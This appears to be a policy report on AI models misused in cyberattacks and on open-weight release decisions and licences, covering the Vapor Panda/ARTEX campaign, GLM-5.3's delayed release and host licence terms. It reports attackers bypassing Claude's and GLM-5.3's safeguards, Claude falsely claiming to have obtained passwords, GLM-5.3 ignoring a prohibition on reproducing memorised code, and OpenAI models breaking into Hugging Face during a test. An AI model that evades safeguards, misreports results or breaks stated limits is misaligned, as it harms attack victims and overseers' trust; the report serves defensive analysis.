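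### Whom the attackers targeted

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names the group Vapor Panda. Over 11 days from 17 October, a single server directed the group's attacks on more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group got deep into two Latin American foreign ministries and probably broke into a third.

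The number of successful attacks is less clear. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) cites a figure of about 140, roughly 70% of the targets, that CrowdStrike gave the news site CyberScoop. This figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. The attackers breached at least nine, and the true number is probably much higher.

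### What the model contributed

The DeepSeek model worked inside ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides the tasks of an intrusion among several agents. A person set the goals and gave instructions in Chinese at important points. The agents worked out the steps in between, tried several routes at once and switched when one failed. CrowdStrike concludes, in a report quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, that this probably lets one operator attack more targets at once than would be feasible by hand.

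Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a human attacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. ARTEX relies heavily on trial and error, so its attacks are not more effective in the same proportion. Vapor Panda also attacked industries it had not attacked before, such as pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy, in the first campaign where CrowdStrike has seen it use AI.

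The group used familiar methods. At one Greek government body, the attackers read email using keys that it had probably not changed since 2022. Changing the keys would have blocked this access, whatever model the attackers had.

The model's contribution is hard to separate from ARTEX's. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Vapor Panda used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate. Copies of DeepSeek's weights would also still circulate if the company withdrew them.

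### How CrowdStrike found out

CrowdStrike learned most of this because the attackers' carelessness intermittently exposed files on their server, including lists of targets and transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts are unusually direct evidence of what the operator asked for and what the agents did.

The link to China and the count of victims depend much more on CrowdStrike's judgement. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor an article about it on the news site BleepingComputer cites confirmation from a government or a victim. Partial support comes from Greece, where the head of the national cybersecurity authority has confirmed that a known Chinese group attacked the foreign ministry. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects that attack to Vapor Panda, but CrowdStrike did not name the Greek body it described. CrowdStrike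 also sells the kind of monitoring software it advises organisations to install, so it benefits when people take such attacks seriously.

### Whether the attackers ran the weights themselves

Public accounts don't establish whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines or paid for a hosted service. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* comes closest to an answer. It suggests that the group may have saved a lot of money by running models itself, but cites no source for this.

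Saving money seems a weak reason to self-host. CrowdStrike found that the planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion. In AISI's range tests, 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices. At that rate the intrusion would have cost about $17, and 200 like it about $3,300. Renting an eight-chip server for 11 days, at the illustrative $24 an hour used earlier, would have cost about $6,300. The attackers may have used a different version of the model or a different mix of tokens, but DeepSeek's service is so cheap that self-hosting would have had to offer something else, such as secrecy, which might not matter much to a group with nothing to fear from a Chinese company's logs.

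This uncertainty limits what the case shows about open weights. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account. In that case, a closed model with equally weak safeguards would have been just as useful to the attackers. If the group ran the weights itself, no company could have intervened.

### GTG-1002 and what a provider can see

Anthropic dealt with a similar campaign on its closed model a year earlier. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and in November it attributed this to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

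| | GTG-1002 | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude (closed) | DeepSeek (open-weight) |
| Targets | About 30 | More than 200 |
| Confirmed intrusions | A handful | Nine |
| How the campaign came to light | Anthropic noticed it on its own service | The attackers exposed their server |
| Response | Anthropic banned the accounts and warned victims | CrowdStrike warned victims and published signs to look for |

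Because the group's requests passed through its service, Anthropic could read them, connect accounts that behaved alike and identify organisations under attack. It could also see where the model failed, such as when Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Over about ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and informed the authorities. CrowdStrike could not cut Vapor Panda off from the main model the group was using, and CyberScoop reported that the campaign was still active after CrowdStrike published its findings.

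Some of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic acted, though, and a banned group can open new accounts or switch to another model. Anthropic's description of the intrusions is also hard to check. Several security researchers complained that it included no technical details that would help others look for the same attackers.

Attackers went on using Claude in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, four groups attacked targets including Argentine healthcare organisations and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia between May and August. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, and all four got around the safeguards. So a provider that can see misuse does not necessarily stop it in time.

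Some attackers mix products from open and closed developers. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign that combined DeepSeek's V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Code against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so its use does not by itself mean that Anthropic saw the requests.

### Why the records miss misuse of open models

When attackers run a model privately, the only full record of their requests is on their own machines. Help Net Security describes an AI-directed attack on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. Kaspersky's researchers stress that all the "intelligent" work stays on the attacker's side, while the actions carried out on the victim's computer are familiar ones. The speed of an attack may suggest to an investigator that AI was involved, but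 it does not reveal which model was used.

In The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating work to AI. TeamT5 also could not always identify the model. In one attack on a Taiwanese company's email system, it could say only that the Chinese model involved was probably DeepSeek.

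Suppose attackers carry out 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with privately run open ones. Providers detect half the campaigns on their own services, and outside researchers independently discover 5% of all campaigns through exposed servers. The records would contain about 52 campaigns with closed models and five with open ones. Someone comparing these totals would conclude that attackers misuse closed models ten times as often, although the true numbers are equal.

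Exposed servers are a fairer source for this comparison, because attackers can leave a server open whichever model they use. CrowdStrike found both Vapor Panda and the four groups in WIRED's article that way. Vapor Panda relied mainly on DeepSeek, while the other four groups together used mostly versions of Claude, so at least some attackers still find closed models worth the trouble. But the sample is only five groups, all of them careless, and careful attackers are probably more likely to run a model privately.

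Incident databases can add their own errors. *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, based on a press article. It records TeamT5's finding about a large number of attacks as a single incident, so counting entries would greatly understate the misuse. Its title also exaggerates DeepSeek's role by attributing the whole increase to it, whereas TeamT5 said that attackers used a mix of open models and sometimes American ones.

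A low count of recorded misuse is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe. It isn't evidence of widespread hidden misuse either, since records would also be few if private misuse were rare.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during an internal security test. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public service would have detected the incident as unsafe. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew which model was behind the attack.

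Hugging Face wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the log to frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

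Hugging Face reports that a monitoring system built on unnamed language models detected the attack, and it mentions using GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) overstate the model's role by writing that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack.

Hugging Face does not name the models that blocked its analysis, but DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the analysis was blocked about two weeks after Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter. The US government's concern about attackers may therefore have made Fable less useful to a defender, though Opus blocked the analysis too.

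Hugging Face is the best-known site for sharing open models, so it has an interest in promoting them. But it says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, says Chinese hackers choose DeepSeek because it is relatively powerful and has very few cyber safeguards, while Western models take much more effort to misuse. Ding and Anderson write in Bloomberg that hackers also like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings.

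Hosted services can also combine weak safeguards with low prices, however, and the attackers who used Claude evidently thought a better model was worth the extra effort. TeamT5 had also recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a more capable open-weight model, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. If TeamT5 is right, the cyber capability lag is an imperfect guide to misuse, because attackers may settle for an older model that is cheap and has weak safeguards.

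The case for defensive use starts from the difficulty Hugging Face ran into. A filter that judges only the text of a request will struggle to tell an investigator from an attacker, because both may submit the same commands. Safeguards can therefore obstruct honest users more than determined criminals, since an attacker can look for a way around the filter or use a different model, while an investigator may have only hours to limit the damage.

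Closed providers could fix much of this by checking defenders' identities in advance and relaxing the filters for them, much as Anthropic selects the organisations that may use Mythos Preview. But a company not yet approved might have to apply during an attack, and approved defenders would still have to send sensitive evidence to the provider. An open-weight model solves both problems for anyone with the hardware to run it. It also gives attackers the same freedom and privacy, and its developer cannot limit these to defenders.

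Many potential victims, such as the educational institutions in Kaspersky's investigation, are unlikely to have the hardware to run GLM-5.2. They could use a hosting provider, but would then lose the privacy that Hugging Face valued. Many victims also need basic security work more than a better model. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, says that attackers using ARTEX still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. A model can help find such weaknesses, and Z.ai used GLM-5.3 this way before publishing its weights, but someone still has to fix them.

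Current evidence for the benefit to Hugging Face is stronger than the evidence for harm from open weights specifically. Hugging Face says that it ran GLM-5.2 itself and explains why, whereas nobody has shown that Vapor Panda needed downloadable weights. But one successful investigation is a small benefit compared with the harm from a campaign on the scale CrowdStrike describes, and better-hidden campaigns may exist.

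### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The easiest question to answer is where the attackers ran their models. The files CrowdStrike recovered may show whether ARTEX sent its requests to DeepSeek's service, another host or a private machine. DeepSeek and other hosts could also search their logs for signs of the campaign. If most such groups use hosted services, better monitoring by hosts would address much of the problem without limiting the release of weights.

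It would also help to know what attackers do after a closed provider bans them. If they switch to an open-weight model and continue at the same pace, open weights are undermining the provider's controls. If they slow down or give up, those controls still protect people despite open models. Researchers could find out by tracking a banned group's methods and targets, if Anthropic and other closed developers shared enough detail for others to recognise the group.

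Attack totals alone can't show the effect of releasing open-weight models. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in part of October, but ARTEX was also spreading at the time. A more useful comparison would track attacks before and after the release of a capable open-weight model, separately for groups that adopted it and groups that did not. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of their recent models, which allows another before-and-after comparison. If attackers keep using older DeepSeek models, the reductions will have little effect in the short run.

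Companies could record how often guardrails block defenders' legitimate investigations and how long it takes to get an exception. Researchers could give teams logs from the same staged intrusion and randomly assign each team an ordinary closed model, a closed model with relaxed filters for approved defenders, or an open-weight model on its own servers. If the teams with relaxed filters did as well as those with the open-weight model, the remaining advantage of open weights would be privacy and independence from the provider. The trial should include hospitals and schools as well as technology companies, because Hugging Face had expertise and equipment that most victims lack.

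## GLM-5.3: weights held back for a safety review

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after publishing GLM-5.2, but judged it too good at hacking to release in the same way. The company said the model's cyber ability had developed faster than expected, and held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service. In The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 28 August.

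This was a quick staged release. OpenAI made the idea well known with GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019 and released in increasingly large versions until November. A delay is useful only if, during it, the developer learns something that could change its decision or defenders fix something that attackers would have exploited.

### How the cyber ability developed

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the training that follows the long main run on text. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai put the model in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, where it attempted tasks and a separate grading agent scored the results.

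Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI, the company did not intend the model to become so much better at exploiting them. Z.ai's description of the cyber ability as "emergent" is therefore only partly right.

Filtering the training documents would probably not have prevented this, because the model learned by practising. The earlier tests of GLM-5.2 gave little warning either, as CAISI tested that model only by prompting it. Two months later, further training had more than doubled its score on one exploitation test. GLM-5.2's weights have been public since June, so a well-funded attacker could attempt similar training, though few could match Z.ai's programme.

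### Z.ai's scores

The table gives the figures from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The first two rows are percentages, and the last two are numbers of tasks solved out of 869.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
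| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

News reports attribute the Fable 5 scores to Mythos 5. The difference matters because Fable 5's stronger safeguards could lower its scores.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks built from real flaws in C and C++ programs. The Italian technology company noze explains in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the model has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw, which is easier than discovering a new one. The test has four levels, which reveal different amounts about the flaw. An older model solved 3.45% of the tasks at the hardest level and 17.12% at the easiest, and Z.ai does not state in its card which level it used. GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points over Fable 5 is about 11 tasks in a single run, which could easily be luck.

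ExploitBench, the Chrome test that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, awards credit for 16 milestones on the way to a full attack. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is therefore an average across milestones, not the share of attacks it completed. The card does not report how often GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level, which K3 never reached.

ExploitGym tests whether models can produce working attacks on ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Z.ai rescaled the test's "hours" using each model's usual speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, so they are not clock hours. noze's follow-up article *GLM-5.3* interprets this as giving every model the same number of tokens. But Z.ai's footnote could also mean that it converted tokens into time at those speeds. Two hours would then allow GLM-5.3 about 828,000 tokens and K3 only 288,000, which might explain some of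 the gap between their scores. Z.ai did not list the closed models among those it ran on this test, so their scores probably come from elsewhere.

Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them or carrying out complete operations, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

Outside tests after the release broadly confirm that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's testing, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The article also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put its lag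 at around four months. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment.

### What the review did to the model

During the delay, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai also planned a "trusted access" programme that would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. The Standard describes three added protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks.

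Only the training carries over to downloaded copies. Z.ai admits in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that it cannot control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, indefinitely require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models.

The refusal training doesn't seem to have achieved much. Irregular tested the hardened version that Z.ai officially released, and it refused none of the offensive tasks. Anthropic found that relatively simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards. Some of the compliance Irregular saw may be intentional, because its attacks took place in simulated networks and Z.ai wanted the model to help with authorised security testing. But an attacker can also claim to be authorised, and the model has no way to check.

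Irregular found another problem that a review might have caught. According to Help Net Security, the researchers explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. A company that gives the model access to its systems would want to know this, even if nobody there intends harm.

The model card contains no results from the safety review and doesn't name the security partners or describe what they tested or what Z.ai changed in response. The only technical report it cites is the one for GLM-5, published months earlier. The card's cyber scores match those Z.ai announced on 14 August, so either the hardening left the model's abilities intact or Z.ai did not repeat the tests afterwards. OpenAI published far more about gpt-oss, including results for versions it had altered to be more dangerous. CAISI and its British counterpart published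 an independent assessment of Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights.

Z.ai may well have done useful work that it did not describe, but without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether any finding would have led the company to wait longer. Z.ai also announced the two-week schedule before it had completed the review, which put some pressure on it to finish on time.

### The ledger

On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of security flaws found with its models. By 18 August it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them rated critical or high. Only 53 had been disclosed. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the finders had agreed to keep the details private while maintainers prepared fixes.

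noze notes that several organisations contributed. The company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 findings, or 56%, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. The ledger is therefore evidence of what security teams can do with Z.ai's models, and it doesn't show what GLM-5.3 can find by itself.

Maintainers would have had to fix about 170 embargoed flaws a day to fix them all before the weights came out. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, had already written in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams" (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). Those projects keep a flaw secret for at most 90 days, so one reported on 14 August could have stayed secret until 12 November, 76 days after GLM-5.3 became available to download.

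Checking reports takes time too. The researchers who made CyberGym had models search for new flaws and got 759 crashes, nine of which they confirmed as previously unknown flaws. Z.ai's partners had presumably discarded many false alarms before adding anything to the ledger, but a maintainer still has to reproduce each flaw, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else.

An embargo also depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, from the same mailing-list discussion, Lang (2026) supports treating a flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else could ask a similar model a similar question. If that is right, releasing GLM-5.3 made the remaining embargoes less useful by giving attackers a better tool for finding the same flaws.

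The release added to an existing risk. Attackers already had GLM-5.2 and other capable models, and some of the findings may have come from those older models. The two weeks gave the selected partners a head start, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Both helped, but they probably reached only a small share of the projects in the ledger before 28 August.

### A licence with a security review for large hosts

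GLM-5.3 also has a new licence. It follows the MIT text almost word for word, according to noze, which read it on 2 September. It does settle one doubt about GLM-5.2's terms by expressly including weights in its definition of software. It also adds a condition for companies that meet both of these tests:

- They let other people run or fine-tune the model, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
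- Together with their affiliates, they have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months.

Such a company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works. The condition doesn't apply to end-user products that build the model into specific features, or to services that only pass requests to another host.

A cloud company the size of Amazon would therefore need Z.ai's approval to sell general access to GLM-5.3. Neither a large bank using the model in its own app nor a five-person start-up renting it to anonymous customers would need approval.

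This threshold is a strange way to divide companies if the aim is security. The hosts most likely to be careless fall below it, while the biggest hosts usually have the most staff to vet customers and investigate abuse. The clause also doesn't cover attackers who run the model privately.

The clause makes more sense commercially. Large cloud companies are best placed to take customers from Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai needs the income. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea calls the company's commercial footing "completely unsustainable". A review with no published criteria would let Z.ai delay a rival or negotiate a payment, though there is no public evidence that it has done either.

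Because Z.ai is on the US Entity List, an American host would also have to check that export rules allowed it to answer detailed questions about its security systems.

The condition puts GLM-5.3 outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source because it makes one kind of use depend on the licensor's permission. It doesn't mention territory, so the licence still has no regional limits. For nearly everyone who might download the model, the licence works like the MIT licence.

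### GLM-5.3-Flash

People had already been using the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on the model marketplace OpenRouter and elsewhere under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. Z.ai released its weights under the MIT licence on the same day it revealed the model's identity. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports this release but lists the larger model's weights as still due, so Flash came out during the delay.

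Flash has 321 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. At 8 bits per weight, Flash would fit on three H200 chips instead of the six GLM-5.3 would need. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the larger model.

A smaller model may need less caution, depending on what it can do, but Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 includes no cyber scores for Flash. If Flash is much weaker than the larger model at building attacks, releasing it immediately was reasonable. If it has most of the larger model's ability, Z.ai released that ability in the version more people can run.

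### Who should decide, and what would stop a release

Z.ai decided for itself when to release GLM-5.3. It did not publish the evidence it relied on or state a condition for stopping. Draft Chinese export controls could give the government a say in later releases. Three research proposals from 2026 suggest how developers could make such decisions more carefully.

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai co-published in November, came too late for GLM-5.3. It is voluntary and leaves the release decision with the developer. Since one skilled team can remove a model's refusals and share the modified version with everyone, the relevant evidence is how dangerous the model is without them. A developer should therefore hold back a model if the modified version would be too dangerous even with the controls that Tse and colleagues expect websites and hosts to apply after release. Z.ai's licence places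 a condition on only the largest hosts.

Zhang's taxonomy of attackers, from August, is more useful for choosing the evidence. The developer still chooses, but must first describe the attacker, including how much time they have, which affects the results. In Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 solved 24% more ExploitGym tasks when the limit rose from two hours to six, while Fable 5 solved 36% more. Extra time therefore helps an attacker using GLM-5.3 somewhat less than one using Fable 5, at least over a few hours. Describing the attacker makes test results easier to interpret, but somebody also has to decide how much help for that attacker is too much, because otherwise no result would stop a release.

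*Beyond the Binary* favours graded access, in which whoever controls a model gives it to one group, watches what happens and then decides whether to admit the next. The evidence comes partly from real use, and signs of serious misuse are a reason to stop. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to security partners, then to customers of its hosted service, and finally to everyone. The last step was far bigger than the others because it was the only one Z.ai could not reverse. By 2 September, volunteers' compressed copies from a single source had already been downloaded 74,544 times.

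Graded access works better when the developer commits to a condition for the last step. Z.ai could have promised to hold back the weights until maintainers had fixed, say, nine in ten of the critical flaws in its ledger, or until 90 days had passed, whichever came first. The time limit would stop a few slow projects from blocking the release forever. This condition would have delayed the release by up to 11 more weeks, during which a rival might have published an equally capable model and made the wait pointless. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If he is right, such a condition would help most if several developers adopted it together.

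## Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4 and MiniMax H3: licences with conditions

Z.ai's review for hosts with revenue above $10 billion follows a pattern that Moonshot AI set a month earlier with Kimi K3. Between July and October 2026, Moonshot, Meta and the French company Mistral each published a very large model under terms that work like the MIT licence for most people but require many or all hosts to make a deal with the developer. MiniMax, another Chinese company, withheld rights from everyone in certain countries. These conditions mostly protect the developers' income or limit their legal exposure, and do little to stop anyone who wants to cause harm.

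### Kimi K3's terms for hosts

Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July under its own licence. The licence starts much like the MIT licence and grants the same freedom to use, change and sell the files, expressly including the weights, but it adds two conditions for larger businesses.

The more important condition concerns "Model as a Service" businesses, which give other people access to a language model, usually through an API (a connection that lets customers' software send requests). If such a business and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Z.ai later used essentially the same definition of "Model as a Service", with the same exceptions, for GLM-5.3.

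The revenue can come from any source, and the company needs the agreement for its other commercial uses of K3 as well as for hosting it. A retailer whose sister company rents out language models would need an agreement with Moonshot before putting K3 in a shopping assistant, while a rival without such a sister company would not.

The other condition requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K3" prominently in their interface. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 already required this kind of branding, so only the hosting term is new. Both conditions exempt internal use and use through Moonshot or a host it has certified.

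The hosting term has a fairly obvious commercial motive, though the licence gives no reason for either condition. K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and just holding them in memory takes 12 H200 chips, more than a standard server has. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore pay a company to host it. If K3 were under the MIT licence, Moonshot would have to compete for those customers with companies that had paid nothing towards its training.

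The Indian Express compares K3's terms with those of Meta's Llama models, which require a commercial agreement only above 700 million monthly users. K3's threshold affects far more companies. The newsletter Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Moonshot can therefore decide which established hosts sell K3.

Willison found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter the day Moonshot released the weights, despite the licence condition. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Matching prices would make sense if the hosts had to share their revenue with Moonshot, but this is a guess from the prices alone.

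### Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, on 15 October. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business whose group had revenue above $20 million over the previous 12 months must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before offering the model through an API. Moonshot sets the same revenue threshold over the same period. Developers may use Muse Spark Open to train smaller models, but large-scale commercial use of those models also needs Meta's agreement.

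Financial Express thinks Meta wants to attract developers while preventing cloud companies from profiting freely from its research spending. Meta did not give this reason itself.

On 29 October, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. Mistral advertises it as a European-trained model that organisations can customise and run themselves. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes the licence as a modified MIT licence that allows further training and commercial use. Anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. The article mentions no revenue threshold, so this requirement would apply to companies of any size.

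Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Mistral Large 4* that the new licence is more generous than many had feared. Those fears were reasonable, because Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for an earlier model, grants no rights to people whose company or employer had revenue above $20 million in the previous month. Read literally, it stops an engineer at a large bank from trying that model at home. Under the new terms, the bank can run Large 4 for free.

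The new licence is more restrictive for small hosts. A host with revenue of $50 million a year earns about $4 million a month, so it could sell access to the earlier model without Mistral's permission, but it needs that permission for Large 4. news.at reports no reason for the change. The old licence referred larger companies to Mistral's sales department or its hosted service, which suggests that the restrictions were commercial from the start.

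### MiniMax M2.7 and the complaint about poor hosting

MiniMax tightened its licence terms over successive models. It first labelled its language model M2 as MIT-licensed. *Update LICENSE*, by the MiniMax developer rogeryoungh, later changed the label to "modified-mit". M2.5, from February 2026, came with a separate MiniMax model licence. For M2.7, the company banned all commercial use without its written authorisation. One user linked to a version of the licence from six hours before the release and called it much more reasonable.

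The M2.7 licence from MiniMax (2026) defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". It expressly allows personal use, including writing software with the model on one's own machine. Non-profit organisations and academics may use the model for non-commercial research and education.

Ryan Lee of MiniMax explained the ban in a statement that users discussed on MiniMax's page for the model. He said hosts had been offering models under MiniMax's name that were noticeably worse than the originals. Some hosts compressed the weights too much or formatted prompts incorrectly, and others swapped in a different model. Customers concluded that MiniMax's models were mediocre, and careful hosts got no credit. Lee also acknowledged that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all.

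The complaint is plausible, since CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed that leaving out a recommended prompt lowers scores. But the ban on unauthorised commercial use also affects many companies that have nothing to do with the problem. A firm that runs M2.7 privately for its accountants still needs permission, even though it can't damage MiniMax's reputation with other customers.

Several users suggested relying on trademark law. MiniMax could let anyone host the weights but forbid them to use the MiniMax name unless they met published standards for compression and speed. This would fit the complaint better, and it would work even if copyright does not protect weights. But it would bring in no licence fees, and Lee said the company also wanted "business sustainability". Paid licences for MiniMax's models have since become available. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* offers a monthly plan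 for up to ten people and annual agreements for larger customers.

Other users worried that if a hobbyist used M2.7 to fix a bug in Linux, selling Linux would become illegal. It probably would not, because whether a use is allowed depends on its main purpose, and the licence allows personal coding. However, the copy of the licence that a user pasted into the discussion lacks the list of free uses, so MiniMax may have added the list after people complained. Lee described personal use as having "no strings attached", but a cautious company will follow the licence text rather than an employee's assurance.

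When MiniMax released its next model, M3, users wrote "Thank you team for the improved license" and credited their earlier complaints for the change. Developers who want their models adopted can impose only limited conditions while others offer similar models under the MIT licence.

### Leaving out whole countries

MiniMax H3 generates video, so it is not a language model, but its licence has an unusually broad territorial clause. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, Hugging Face user Shinku quotes the definition of "Excluded Territories": the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. Shinku also asks how this can work when Hugging Face, which distributes the files, is an American company.

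The exclusion covers H3's videos as well as the model. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* quotes a clause that prohibits using or displaying H3's outputs outside the permitted territory. An agency could legally make an advertisement in Singapore and then breach the licence by showing it in Berlin. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to H3, so it benefits if self-hosting looks risky. Companies in permitted countries also need authorisation once their products earn more than $20 million a year.

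MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the American exclusion to a copyright case. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in September 2025 over its video service Hailuo, and in May 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case. MiniMax attributes the other three exclusions to unsettled rules on AI-generated video. It describes the exclusions as "not yet" and promises to review them.

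Customers everywhere can still use H3 through MiniMax's own service. MiniMax says it can apply filters on its own servers but can't ensure that people who download the weights follow local rules. That is true, but a territorial clause doesn't change it. One user observed that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading H3, and that only companies will comply. The clause does let MiniMax say that it never permitted the use, which might or might not help it in court.

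People in the excluded places can apply for a licence. Officially, MiniMax first reviews what they plan to do and confirms that they have suitable safeguards. But Atlas Cloud quotes MiniMax's head of developer relations as saying that applicants "will auto get access". If so, MiniMax collects applicants' names and promises without checking them. The form also required a company name, and at least one hobbyist asked what to enter.

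Meta's exclusion for Llama 4, released in April 2025, is narrower. Individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there get no rights to the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Both Llama 4 models that Meta published are multimodal. People in the EU may still use products that others build with them.

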